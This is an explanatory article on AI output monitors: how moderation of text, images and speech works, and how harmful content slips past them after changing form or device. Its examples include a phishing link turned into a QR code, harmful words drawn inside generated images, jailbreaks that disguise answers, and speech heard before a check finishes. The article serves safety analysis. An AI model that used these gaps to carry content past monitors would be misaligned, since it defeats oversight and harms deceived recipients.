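# How AI outputs pass beyond safety checks when they change form or device

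## What an output monitor sees and where outputs go next

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude produce text, images, speech and computer code, and the companies that run them check much of this output for harm. They usually use an output monitor, which is a classifier or model that inspects what an AI system produces before or while it reaches the recipient. (A classifier is a program that has learned to sort content into categories, such as "harmful" and "harmless".) An output monitor works at one place, usually behind a chat window or the interface through which other programs call the model. People often then paste a paragraph into an email, print a picture, play a recording down a phone line or run a command on their own computer, and the monitor does not check the content at these later steps. Whether anything else does depends on the content's form by then and the device it has reached.

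### Where the monitor sits

Developers can stop a harmful answer at several points before anyone reads it. They train models to decline certain requests, and they can also filter out a request before the model answers or use an output monitor to inspect the answer itself. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, most safety methods work during training, while filters on requests and answers work when someone asks a question.

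The difference is visible to programmers. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, a request that fails the input checks comes back as an error code, and a model's own refusal comes back as ordinary text. If a classifier steps in partway through an answer, the answer breaks off with a marker giving the reason for the stop. (The marker reads "refusal", a little confusingly, since the model was still answering.)

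OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety checks before and after image generation. A language model examines the request before it goes to the image generator. A separate safety model then checks the input text and images, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. For biological risks, automated systems and human reviewers also look for patterns of misuse afterward, and OpenAI suspends some accounts.

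OpenAI tested these safeguards on prompts it wrote to provoke violations. With one of the two new image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a violating picture that a user would have seen. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced a violating picture, the safeguards had a recall (the share of harmful items caught) of about 95%. The test doesn't cover what happens to a picture after it is displayed.

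A check with high recall usually also flags some harmless items, which are called false positives. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a monitoring system at Anthropic that flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so false positives made up an even smaller share of traffic.

Timing matters too, because chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as they write it, which engineers call streaming. *SentGuard* (2026), which proposes a monitor that works sentence by sentence, frames the choice as when to run the monitor. Running it after every token (a word or part of one) is fast but requires one call per token and often means judging an incomplete thought. Running it once on the whole answer gives it all the context, but it cannot step in before the answer is complete. SentGuard checks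 each sentence while the model writes the next, and displays only sentences that have passed.

Commercial services offer several of these arrangements. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each piece of a response until it has been scanned. A faster mode sends pieces immediately and scans them in the background, so a user may receive objectionable passages before the service blocks later ones. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a free classification service, scores for a streamed answer arrive only when the full output exists. A late result does little harm if the text stays in the window where it appeared, but it is much less useful if the reader has already copied the text elsewhere.

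A monitor at the source can read the request alongside the answer, which helps because some answers look harmless until one knows the question. Cunningham and colleagues compared an older system, which judged requests and answers separately, with one that read them together. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the newer, less than half the rate. Two is a small number for estimating a rate, but one would expect the newer system to do better. Downstream checks are any later inspections of the content, such as an email filter, a browser warning, a platform's moderation or a printer's block on certain jobs. They normally receive the content without the conversation that produced it.

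Safety planners rely on more than one check. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the International AI Safety Report, compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Training comes first, then filters at deployment, then monitoring after release, which includes provenance marks (metadata, watermarks or labels that record where content came from). If a harm gets through a hole in one slice, the next may still stop it. This reasoning holds as long as the content reaches the next safeguard in a form that safeguard can stop.

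### Following one link along two routes

A channel is a path that content takes after an AI system produces it, together with the form the content has on that path. A hop is one step along the path, from one program, device, person or object to the next. Modality is the form of the content, which can be text, image, audio, video or a physical object. A device boundary is the point where content leaves equipment covered by one set of checks for equipment covered by another set or by none. Applicability means that a check is present at a hop and can read the content in its current form.

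Suppose a fraudster asks an AI system for a short notice telling staff to confirm their payroll details, and adds a link to a fake sign-in page. The output monitor may let the notice through, because the wording is much like that of a genuine notice and the monitor may have no information about the page behind the link.

In the first version, the link goes out as text to an employee's work address. Microsoft documents the checks a company can add to this route with Safe Links, part of Defender for Office 365. Filters first examine the sender's network address and the message for signs of spam and malware. Safe Links scans the link before delivery and, with the recommended settings, holds the message until the scan is finished. It also rewrites the link so that a click goes to Microsoft's servers first. When the employee clicks, the service checks the link again and shows a warning page if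 it is now on a list of malicious sites.

Rewriting makes the check part of the link, so the check goes with the message if the employee forwards it by hand. The work computer may have further defences after the click: a browser that looks up the site's reputation, a company proxy that screens web traffic, and a password manager that will not offer the saved password on an unfamiliar site.

In the second version, the fraudster turns the same link into a QR code, and the employee scans it from the screen with a personal phone. The filters on the sender and the message still apply, but the link is checked only if the mail filter can decode QR codes, as some filters now can. Microsoft's *MDO QR Code Phishing Datasheet* describes a filter that extracts the link from the code while the message is in transit and passes it to the ordinary link checks. WeLiveSecurity's *How QR-code phishing can slip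 past corporate security measures* (2026) reports that the security company ESET's scanner does much the same.

Decoding a QR code restores only part of the protection that a text link had. In *Attack Techniques*, Microsoft security engineer ericlaw (2023) pointed out that mail software cannot rewrite a QR code as it rewrites a link, so a filter can check the address when the email arrives but not again when the employee opens it. Scanning also moves the address to a phone, where the browser may have a weaker reputation service and traffic may bypass the company proxy. Without a password manager, a request to type in a password by hand also seems less odd. The employee is left to rely mostly on checking the browser's address bar and any preview the camera app offers. ericlaw warns that the preview can mislead, because many well-known sites have pages that forward visitors elsewhere.

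| Hop | Link as text, opened on a work computer | Link as QR code, opened on a personal phone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system to fraudster | Output monitor reads the notice, and the link if the system wrote it in | Output monitor reads the notice; it never meets the code if the fraudster makes that elsewhere |
| Fraudster to work mailbox | Sender, spam and malware filters; link scan; link rewriting | Sender, spam and malware filters; link scan only if the filter decodes QR codes |
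| Mailbox to web page | Second link check at the click, with a warning page | Camera preview, if the phone offers one |
| Web page to stolen password | Browser reputation service, company proxy, password manager, address bar | Address bar; perhaps a weaker reputation service |

The two columns concern the same web address and the same employee, but each check in the left column can work as intended and still give no protection in the right. In its review of email threats in early 2026, Microsoft describes QR codes as a way for attackers to exploit the limits of text-based scanning and move victims to phones that no company manages.

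### Three ways a check can lapse

**The check is absent at that hop.** Microsoft gives an example from its guardrails for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. A developer sets a filter for violent content on the user's request and the agent's final answer, but not on the agent's calls to its tools. The service then does not scan what the agent sends to a tool or what comes back. A stricter filter on the underlying model does not help, because the agent's settings replace the model's entirely. A check can also be absent temporarily: Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that when the filter for model outputs is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the reply includes an error note that developers can check.

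**A check may be in place but not cover the output's format.** OpenAI's moderation model accepts text and images but does not classify audio. Several of its categories, including harassment, hate and advice on committing crimes, work only on text, and the service returns a score of 0 in those categories for an image sent without text. The same instructions for a crime might score high as a paragraph and 0 as a photograph of that paragraph. A careless developer could mistake that 0 for a clean result. The service reports which kinds of input each score covers, but the developer's program has to check this.

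**The check judged the content before a later step changed it.** Microsoft describes an imaginary employee, Jim, whose company has turned off link rewriting and relies on checking links when they are clicked, which only some email programs support. Jim's program doesn't. A link in a message he received was harmless when it arrived, so the scan passed it. Someone later put a malicious page behind the link without changing the message. Jim's case also involves a missing check, the one at the click, and lapses often combine like this in practice.

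Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If a check is absent, a new one is needed at that hop. A check that cannot read the output's form needs a decoder, a transcriber or a model that handles images, since more training on text will not help a filter open a picture. When a verdict has gone stale, the best remedy is usually to check again closer to the moment of use. A monitor that reads a message in full and wrongly passes it has made a mistake rather than lapsed. Its recall is too low, and better training may help.

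### Neighbouring subjects

Much of the research on AI misuse is about getting a model to produce forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues define jailbreaks as prompting strategies that aim to get around safeguards and extract harmful information. A change of form or device happens after the model has produced the content, and it may not need a jailbreak, since an office assistant writes things like the payroll notice every day. The two subjects overlap when a jailbreak makes the model disguise its own answer, because the monitor at the source then cannot read it.

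Microsoft uses the term "indirect attack" for a different problem, in which a third party hides commands in a document and an AI system that processes the document may obey them. The danger there comes from the system's input rather than its output. But one system's output can become another's input, so an output that passes beyond safety checks can lead to an indirect attack on the second system.

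In steganography, parties agree on a way to hide a message so that an observer does not notice it exists. The QR code in the example, by contrast, is in plain view, and any phone can read it. The fraudster has no agreement with the employee and relies on a reasonable guess about what people do when they see a QR code.

### Willing and deceived recipients

How much a lapse matters depends a good deal on who receives the output. A willing recipient wants the content and will help recover it, whereas a deceived recipient does not know what the content does and is harmed by it.

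Willing recipients will decode, retype or reassemble outputs, and they will accept a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much worse the answers became under two jailbreaks that disguise the output. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under the two disguises. The difference between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find others that lower the score less.

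A deceived recipient will not knowingly do any of that work, so the content has to arrive in a form that people handle without thinking. QR codes suit this well because, as WeLiveSecurity notes, scanning them has become part of daily life. Defenders therefore have fewer forms to worry about when the recipient is deceived. Warnings are also more useful in this case, because a deceived person who understands one has a reason to stop, whereas a willing person will click past it. Blocking access is still safer, and Microsoft advises companies not to let employees continue from its warning page to the original site.

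One channel can have both willing and deceived recipients. The fraudster who asked for the payroll notice is a willing recipient at the first hop, and the employee is a deceived one at the last. The output monitor has the fraudster's request but no information about the employee, who may be reading the notice on a device that has never been connected with the company behind the monitor.

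## Text inside generated images

Image generators can now produce pictures with legible words in them, such as posters, road signs and labelled diagrams. People read these words as easily as typed ones, but most programs that check typed text cannot read them. The change from text to image happens inside the AI company's own system, before anyone receives the picture, so the company is unusually well placed to deal with it. The company has both the request and the finished picture, and it can alter the model.

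A company can extract the words from the picture and run a text classifier on them. It can also use a multimodal model (one that handles both images and text) to classify the picture as a whole, or change the generator so that it no longer writes the harmful words.

### Why a text filter misses words in a picture

A text file stores each letter as a numerical code, so the word "poison" is the same six codes wherever it appears. An image file stores colour values for a grid of pixels. A letter in an image is a pattern across perhaps a few hundred of those pixels, and the pattern changes with the font, size, angle and background. A classifier that works on character codes therefore can't check text stored this way.

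Image filters often miss harmful text inside a picture because developers trained many of them to recognise scenes such as nudity or bloodshed. Such a filter may allow an image of a cartoon panda holding a sign with a racial slur on it, since the scene itself is harmless.

Harmful text inside generated images is a fairly new problem, because early image generators produced garbled lettering. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A text encoder turns the user's request into numbers that steer each step. Newer diffusion models combine several text encoders, some of them borrowed from language models, and produce legible lettering. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested seven generators and found that safety systems still miss harmful wording in pictures that otherwise look harmless.

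### Extracting the words and classifying them

Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of text back into characters, which a company can then check with the text classifier it already has. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works and releases the test set as ToxicBench, the first open benchmark for offensive text in generated images.

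The dataset contains 437 English slurs, chosen from 2,954 because Detoxify, an open-source classifier for toxic language, scored them above 0.9 out of 1. The slurs are inserted into 218 request templates, such as one for a little panda holding a sign. The training set uses 337 of the slurs and the test set uses the other 100, which gives 21,800 test requests. No slur appears in both sets, so a method can't succeed just by memorising the words it was trained on.

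They then ran OCR on pictures from five open generators and passed the extracted text to Detoxify. For comparison, they tried two detectors built to recognise unsafe scenes. Each percentage is the share of pictures with offensive words that a method caught.

| Generator | Multiheaded Detector (scenes) | Stable Diffusion filter (scenes) | OCR, then Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
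| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

Checking the text extracted from the images worked better than both scene detectors on every generator. The Stable Diffusion filter did better than one might expect because it relies on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions and so detects some of the text in the pictures.

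Detoxify recognises all of these words when someone types them, so nearly everything missing from the last column was lost in converting the words to an image and back to text. Small spelling mistakes cause much of this loss. A slur with one wrong letter may get a low toxicity score even though any reader would recognise it. FLUX spells best of the five, and the method works best on its pictures. Some of the misses for Stable Diffusion XL may be harmless, since a word can be too garbled for either people or software to read.

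The way Kumar and colleagues chose the words also makes the test easy. Only about 15% of the original list passed the Detoxify threshold. Some of the other words are probably inoffensive on their own, but some must be slurs that Detoxify detects poorly, and the method would presumably do worse on those. The comparison also uses only offensive words, so it measures each method's recall but not its false positives.

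A second weakness would remain even if the OCR were perfect, because extracting the text discards the rest of the picture. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which refers to a disease when it appears on a hospital wall but can be an offensive reference to a sexual preference when it appears beside people from certain ethnic groups. None of the ready-made text detectors they tried flagged such terms.

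A multimodal model that reads words in context can help with misspellings, but it can also report text that isn't in the image. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) used a plain OCR program for the experiments in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* because they had noticed that multimodal readers tended to guess the text from the surrounding scene, even when the text wasn't there. A safety monitor that did the same could flag an image for a slur it doesn't contain.

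### Changing the generator

A person who downloads an open model can run it without a filter, so Kumar and colleagues looked for ways to make the model itself safer before release.

Researchers first tried three existing methods. AURA finds the artificial neurons that are active when a model produces toxic text and reduces their activity. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder to treat unsafe requests like similar safe ones. ESD retrains the generator to steer away from a concept, but it doesn't work with Stable Diffusion 3, so they tested it on a much older model. That model rarely produced correctly spelled text, so the result is weak evidence of how ESD would perform on newer models.

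Their own method also retrains the text encoder. For each offensive word they had GPT-4 suggest a harmless one that resembled it, such as "stuff bag" for "scumbag". They then adjusted the encoder to reduce this quantity:

CosSimLoss( M̂(harmful request), M\*(harmless request) )

M\* is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and M̂ is the copy in training. The loss falls as the two sets of numbers point in more similar directions. If training succeeds, the rest of the generator receives roughly the numbers for "stuff bag" when the user types "scumbag". Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP encoders, and the researchers retrained both. They left out its third encoder, T5, which could otherwise have passed on the meaning of the original word.

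How much the treatment damaged harmless text depends heavily on the measure. One measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of characters in the picture that belong to the requested word with the share of the word's characters that appear in the picture. A perfect score is 100. The score for offensive words fell from 92.6 to 69.1, as intended, but the score for harmless words, which the treatment was supposed to protect, fell further, from 90 to 60.

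Kumar and colleagues rely more on their own measure, the n-gram Levenshtein distance. It finds the part of the picture's text closest to the requested word and counts the single-character changes between them. This distance grew by 2.05 for offensive words and by 0.75 for harmless ones. AURA's figures were 2.56 and 2.20, and Safe-CLIP's were 2.77 and 2.75, so both distorted harmless words almost as much as offensive ones.

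There is a good argument for the newer measure, because generators often add text that nobody requested (a picture of a newspaper may include whole columns), and F1 penalises every extra character even when the requested word is perfectly legible. Still, a new method that looks selective on its inventors' measure but not on a standard one needs more evidence. Safe-CLIP does better by F1, losing about 33 points on offensive words and 24 on harmless ones. A long word can also remain readable at a distance of two or three characters, and Kumar and colleagues show one sexual phrase that was still easy to read after the treatment.

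A narrower change might do less damage. Staniszewski and colleagues looked for the parts of a diffusion model that control which words appear in its images. They generated an image from one prompt and stored the values that carry the prompt's text into each attention layer, where the model relates the text to the image. They then generated an image from a second prompt, substituted the stored values one layer at a time, and checked which substitutions changed the words in the image. In Stable Diffusion 3, one layer out of 24 controlled the words, and it held 0.23% of the model's parameters. In DeepFloyd IF it was one layer out of 22, and in Stable Diffusion XL it was three out of 70.

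The researchers use this to replace toxic text during image generation, without extra computation and with little change to the rest of the scene. But in Stable Diffusion 3, the replacement words scored lower than the original words, at 0.33 compared with 0.54 on a 0-to-1 version of F1.

Both approaches suit slurs, where a particular word causes the harm. They are much less useful against harmful instructions, which consist mostly of ordinary words such as "heat", "filter" and "dry". A generator that could no longer write these words would also be unable to produce harmless text that needs them, such as recipes.

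This has become the more important case since ToxicBench appeared. ToxicBench tested generators from 2023 and 2024 with requests for a single word or short phrase on a sign or T-shirt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a model that can produce dense text and, in its thinking mode, search the web and reason about a request before drawing. Better spelling makes OCR more reliable, as the FLUX result suggests, but it also means one picture can hold a page of instructions.

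### Judging the whole picture

OpenAI uses the whole-picture approach for Images 2.0. A prompt layer checks the request before generation. An image layer, a multimodal model trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks the finished picture and any pictures the user supplied.

To test the two layers, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce violations in every category it tracks and generated 3,112 images from them. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 broke policy. For each of these, OpenAI checked whether the prompt layer would have blocked the request and whether the image layer would have blocked the image. In normal use, a request blocked by the prompt layer never produces an image, so measuring each layer alone requires a test like this.

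OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode. Few images broke policy on the first run, so it ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke policy | 685 (22.0% of images) | 464 (6.7% of images) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
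| Caught by the prompt layer alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Caught by neither | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

A second layer is most valuable if it catches what the first one misses. If the two layers' misses were independent, like two coin tosses, one could multiply the miss rates to find how much gets past both. In standard mode the image layer missed 12.7% of the violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%:

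0.127 × 0.228 ≈ 0.029

Of the 685 images, 27 (3.9%) got past both layers, compared with about 20 (2.9%) expected if the layers' misses were independent. Images that are hard for one layer to catch seem to be a bit harder for the other too. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer caught, but only 69% of those that the image layer missed. With numbers this small, the difference is only just larger than one would expect by chance.

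In thinking mode the same calculation gives 0.231 × 0.522 ≈ 0.120, or about 56 images, against an actual 58, so the two layers' misses look almost independent. This estimate is less certain than it would be with 464 separate requests, because several of the images may come from the same one. One layer checks the words of a request and the other checks a picture, so they plausibly make rather different mistakes. Two text filters in a row would probably share more of their mistakes.

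At first sight thinking mode looks much less safe, since the layers miss 12.5% of violating images rather than 3.9%. But it also produces far fewer violating images, because OpenAI trained the model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture where it can. The share of all images in the test that both broke policy and escaped the layers is the product of the two rates:

- Standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%
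- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%

The results are practically the same. The prompt layer's recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%, which may be a side effect of the model's better behaviour. Once the model responds safely to obviously harmful requests, the remaining violations come mostly from requests that seemed innocent, and a filter on requests will also struggle to catch those.

The image layer's 87.3% isn't directly comparable with the 90.8% that OCR and Detoxify achieved on FLUX. ToxicBench consists entirely of offensive words that a text classifier already knows, whereas OpenAI's test mixes violence, sexual content and everything else in its policies. OpenAI doesn't report separate results for images whose harm lies in their text.

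### When a picture contains instructions

OpenAI examined one kind of harmful text in pictures more closely. It gave Images 2.0 prompts designed to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biological toxins. A bioweapons expert reviewed the results and judged a limited number accurate enough that they might help.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for severe risks, calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches "High" capability in biology. After the expert's review, the company set its safeguards as if Images 2.0 had reached that level. It wrote an image-specific version of its biological policy, which its multimodal monitor applies to every input to the generator and every picture it produces. Checking the inputs matters because someone might upload an existing diagram and ask the model to improve it.

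The card doesn't explain how the image policy differs from the text policy. A separate policy might help because an infographic may show the order of the steps with arrows and the quantities with a drawing of a measuring cup, and rules written for paragraphs may not make clear whether that counts as an instruction.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images in this risk category and found recall and precision comparable to those of its text monitors, but it published neither figure. Precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, can't be measured on harmful images alone, since every flag would then be correct. OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless images it used, if any. A monitor for biology diagrams could easily flag harmless ones from school textbooks, and readers can't tell from the published result whether this one does.

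For Images 2.5, released later in 2026, OpenAI added a different kind of test. It took questions that it already used to assess language models and told the image model to draw a picture containing its working and a final answer. It then graded only the final answer, by the usual criteria. This makes it possible to compare a model that answers in pictures with one that answers in text. Neither of the two new models reached the High threshold in biology or in cybersecurity. (For Images 2.0 OpenAI had seen no need for concern about cybersecurity, on the grounds that an image model can't create and run code.)

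This result doesn't overturn the expert's finding, because the expert considered whether particular pictures might help a novice, and a picture could do that even if the model can't answer difficult questions. Grading only the final answer also ignores any useful information in the model's working, and a spelling mistake in the answer might lose the model a mark. OpenAI kept the biological policy and its monitor in place for Images 2.5 as a precaution.

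### Harmless labels on a harmless drawing

Suppose a parent asks an image generator for a chart showing how to give a common painkiller. The generator draws a toddler, writes "two tablets every four hours" beside the drawing, and connects the two with an arrow. The text is a normal dose for an adult and the drawing is an ordinary toddler, but together they amount to advice to give a small child an overdose.

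OCR would extract a sentence that appears on millions of medicine packets, and a text classifier would pass it. A detector for unsafe scenes wouldn't flag the toddler. Retraining the generator to avoid offensive words wouldn't help, because the image contains none. The request is innocent, so there are no grounds for blocking it at the prompt layer. The parent is still a deceived recipient, even though nobody in this example means any harm.

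A multimodal monitor at least receives all the information it needs to catch the mistake. It still has to read the label, follow the arrow, recognize that the dose is too high for a toddler and apply a policy that covers dangerous medical advice, and it might fail at any of these steps. I doubt a monitor trained mainly on violent, sexual and hateful content would do well, though a strong general-purpose model might.

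A fair test of whether a safety check combines an image's text with its drawing would use sets of four pictures, each showing a toddler or an adult with a medicine bottle labeled with a child's dose or an adult's dose. Only the toddler with the adult's dose is dangerous. A check that uses only the labels or only the drawings must get at least one picture wrong, because the adult's dose and the toddler each appear in one safe picture and one dangerous one. A monitor that flagged every toddler near a medicine bottle would have perfect recall, but its false positives would show that it ignores the labels.

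ToxicBench can't be used for this because Kumar and colleagues chose words that are offensive by themselves. OpenAI's overall figures may include some pictures of this kind, but they don't show how well the monitor handled them. So the case for judging the whole picture rests more on the obvious failure of the alternatives than on measured success.

Even a perfect monitor can check a label and a drawing together only if both are in the image when it runs. If the generator draws only a toddler and someone later types a dose underneath in a slide program, the monitor correctly passes the drawing, but that result doesn't apply to the finished slide.

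### What a developer's own grading can show

Automated grading is practical for thousands of pictures and works well for comparing versions of a system on the same prompts. OpenAI made such a comparison for Images 2.5. A violating picture reached the user's screen for 1.09% of prompts with the new Sunburst model, 1.41% with the new Flare model and 1.64% with Images 2.0, but OpenAI notes that none of the differences in this measure is statistically significant.

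The published percentages for sexual content fit 193 prompts, with 172 blocked and one violating Sunburst picture let through. Those for "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing" fit 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and seven violating pictures let through. If all the blocked prompts would have led to violations, the safeguards caught over 99% of the sexual content and about 78% of the wrongdoing. Sexual content is usually visible in the scene, while a picture that assists a crime may do so through its text. The gap would therefore make sense if monitors are still worse at checking written information, although OpenAI doesn't say how many of the seven pictures contained writing.

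Some categories are very small. Sunburst let through no extremist pictures, but the percentages suggest that this category had only 39 prompts. With so few prompts, a true failure rate of several percent could easily produce no failures.

Figures from different tests are also hard to compare. In OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0 in standard mode, 0.9% of images violated policy and went undetected. In September, the figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean the model became less safe, since a harder set of prompts or a stricter grader would also raise the figure.

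The most serious limitation is that only pictures the grader labels as violations count as violations. If the grader and the monitor both miss a certain kind of harm, the calculation leaves those pictures out. In the April test the grader passed 2,427 standard-mode images. If 50 of them, about 2%, were harmful in a way that the grader and both safety layers missed, recall would be 658 out of 735, or 89.5%, rather than 96.1%. Ten judgements by one grader don't prevent this error, because a model that can't identify the safe dose for a toddler will probably be wrong all ten times. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors and that its findings apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

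In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had eight people label 1,500 images from five open generators, with at least four votes on each image. They then compared the labels with the results of three moderation tools: Google's ShieldGemma, Amazon Rekognition and OpenAI's moderation service. The tools were usually right when they flagged an image (high precision), but they missed many harmful images (low recall) and were particularly poor at flagging stereotypes and hate speech.

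The study tested general tools rather than the monitor inside ChatGPT, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's results. It also counted mildly harmful images as unsafe, which makes recall look lower than it would under a more lenient standard. The eight labellers, who all had a Greek cultural background, agreed more about sexual content and violence (about 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about hate speech and stereotypes (about 0.6). A more varied group might have agreed less. Where meaning depends on context, some apparent monitor errors may be real differences of opinion.

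In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a version that also makes animated GIFs. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for this version that covers safety evaluations and safeguards. A caption may appear in only some frames of an animation, so a monitor that checks a single still could miss it. OpenAI reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with its tools. At that volume, a monitor that wrongly blocked one harmless image in a thousand would block about 4 million a week. The published tables for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include a false-positive rate.

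## Generated speech

A company can check what its voice assistant tells people in two ways. It can transcribe the speech and run a text classifier on the transcript, much as OCR lets a text classifier check a picture, or it can ask a model that accepts sound to judge the audio directly. With speech, unlike still pictures, the listener hears the first words while the system is still producing the rest, so a check may finish too late.

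### Transcribing the speech or judging the sound

Some voice systems write an answer as text and have a second program read it aloud, so a monitor can check the exact words before anyone hears them. Newer models can produce speech without writing text first. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that takes in and produces sound. A text classifier needs a transcript to check that audio.

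A transcript records little besides the words. "I know where you live" may be a neighbour's offer to drop off a parcel or a threat, and listeners can usually tell which from the tone. A transcript also leaves out which word the speaker stressed, whose voice it was and background sounds, such as a crying child or a police siren.

A transcript may also contain wrong words. OpenAI's developer notes describe newer audio models that make fewer transcription errors in noisy recordings and produce fewer "hallucinations" during silence. Generated speech is usually clean when it leaves the model, so noise is less of a problem for a monitor at the source than for a later check.

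Accents can cause transcription errors even in clean speech. For *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made test recordings with a speech synthesiser and discarded any clip in which the transcription program Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. They discarded 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. The synthesiser, rather than Whisper, may have caused some of these errors.

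### Small transcription errors

A few wrong words can greatly affect a safety check. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) compared text and audio models as judges of spoken conversations. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time in 100 harmless synthetic dialogues to make it unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. A speech synthesiser then spoke the new turn in the original speaker's voice, producing 24,000 dialogues with one unsafe turn each. Five listeners recognised an average of 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues in a sample, but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones.

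Each judge scored every dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For each of the five levels of severity, Ivry and Watanabe calculated how far the judge's average score fell below its average for the safe dialogues. They call the smallest of these falls the judge's sensitivity. Unlike recall, it doesn't involve a threshold for flagging a dialogue.

A text-only Llama model's sensitivity fell from 0.457 on perfect transcripts to 0.282 on transcripts from the larger of two Whisper models, although Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the harm often depends on a few words, so one error can remove the evidence. Such errors can't be the full explanation, because the smaller Whisper model made more than twice as many and Llama's sensitivity was no lower (0.288). They also mention that transcription may alter the structure of the turns. A company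 should test its monitor on the kind of transcripts it will receive, since a low error rate doesn't guarantee good results.

Judging the sound directly didn't solve the problem. The best of the three audio models in the main evaluation, Audio Flamingo 3, reached 0.280 when it had both the sound and a perfect transcript, which is about what the text judge achieved with Whisper's errors. With sound alone it reached 0.154. Even these figures are shaky, because a separate comparison of six audio models in the same paper gives different numbers. Qwen2-Audio, using sound and transcript together, scores 0.231 in the main evaluation and −0.114 in the comparison. (A negative score means that at one or more levels of severity, the judge rated the unsafe dialogues as safer than the safe ones on average.)

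Audio was more useful for ranking harms by severity. With both audio and transcript, the models correctly ordered about 71% of pairs of severity levels for hate, compared with 54% with the transcript alone. For deception, the figures were 76% and 61%.

The test also favours checks that read transcripts, because GPT-4o put the harm in the words. Such checks would probably do much worse on a benchmark of harmless sentences spoken in a threatening tone.

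### When the verdict comes too late

If a voice speaks at 150 words a minute, the listener hears the end of a 15-word opening sentence after six seconds. A monitor that waits for the full sentence and then takes half a second to transcribe and classify it finishes at 6.5 seconds. The system can still stop the second sentence, but the listener has already heard the first. A chat window can remove text before a slow reader gets to it.

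The system could instead hold back each sentence until the monitor has checked it, as *SentGuard* does with text. If the model takes one second to generate the first sentence and the monitor takes half a second to check it, playback can start after 1.5 seconds. The monitor then checks the second sentence while the first is playing, so the listener waits only once.

In tests on text, *SentGuard* detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. At that rate, a voice assistant would cut off about 7 of every 100 safe answers. Some of the tests use harmless requests that look risky, so the rate should be lower in ordinary conversation.

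A delay of 1.5 seconds is also long for a conversation. GPT-4o took 0.32 seconds on average to respond to speech, which is close to human speed. Checking ahead is even harder with full-duplex models, which can listen and speak at the same time. They adjust to interruptions, so the system may have to discard sentences it has already generated and checked.

How much a safety check helps after speech has started playing depends on the harm. A ten-step set of instructions isn't much use if the system stops after the second step, but a threat can be complete in one sentence. Someone deceived by a false claim may not have acted on it yet, so a quick spoken correction can still help. A correction won't help if the recipient wants the harmful content and is recording the call.

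Some checks can run before a sentence ends. A monitor can compare a voice with the expected one after a short stretch of sound, whatever the words are.

### OpenAI's safeguards in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 OpenAI used both transcripts and sound to monitor GPT-4o's voice mode. It transcribed what the user and the model said, ran its existing moderation model on the text, and blocked replies flagged as potentially harmful. It looked for requests for erotic or violent speech in the transcript of the user's words.

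Testers found rare cases in which GPT-4o unintentionally began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI allowed only preset voices, which it had created with actors, and used a separate classifier to check the audio during generation and stop it if the voice didn't match. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. Its precision in English was 0.96, so about 4% of its flags were wrong, and OpenAI acknowledged that the classifier was ending more non-English conversations than necessary. Few other published figures on voice safety measure a monitor that checks generated audio.

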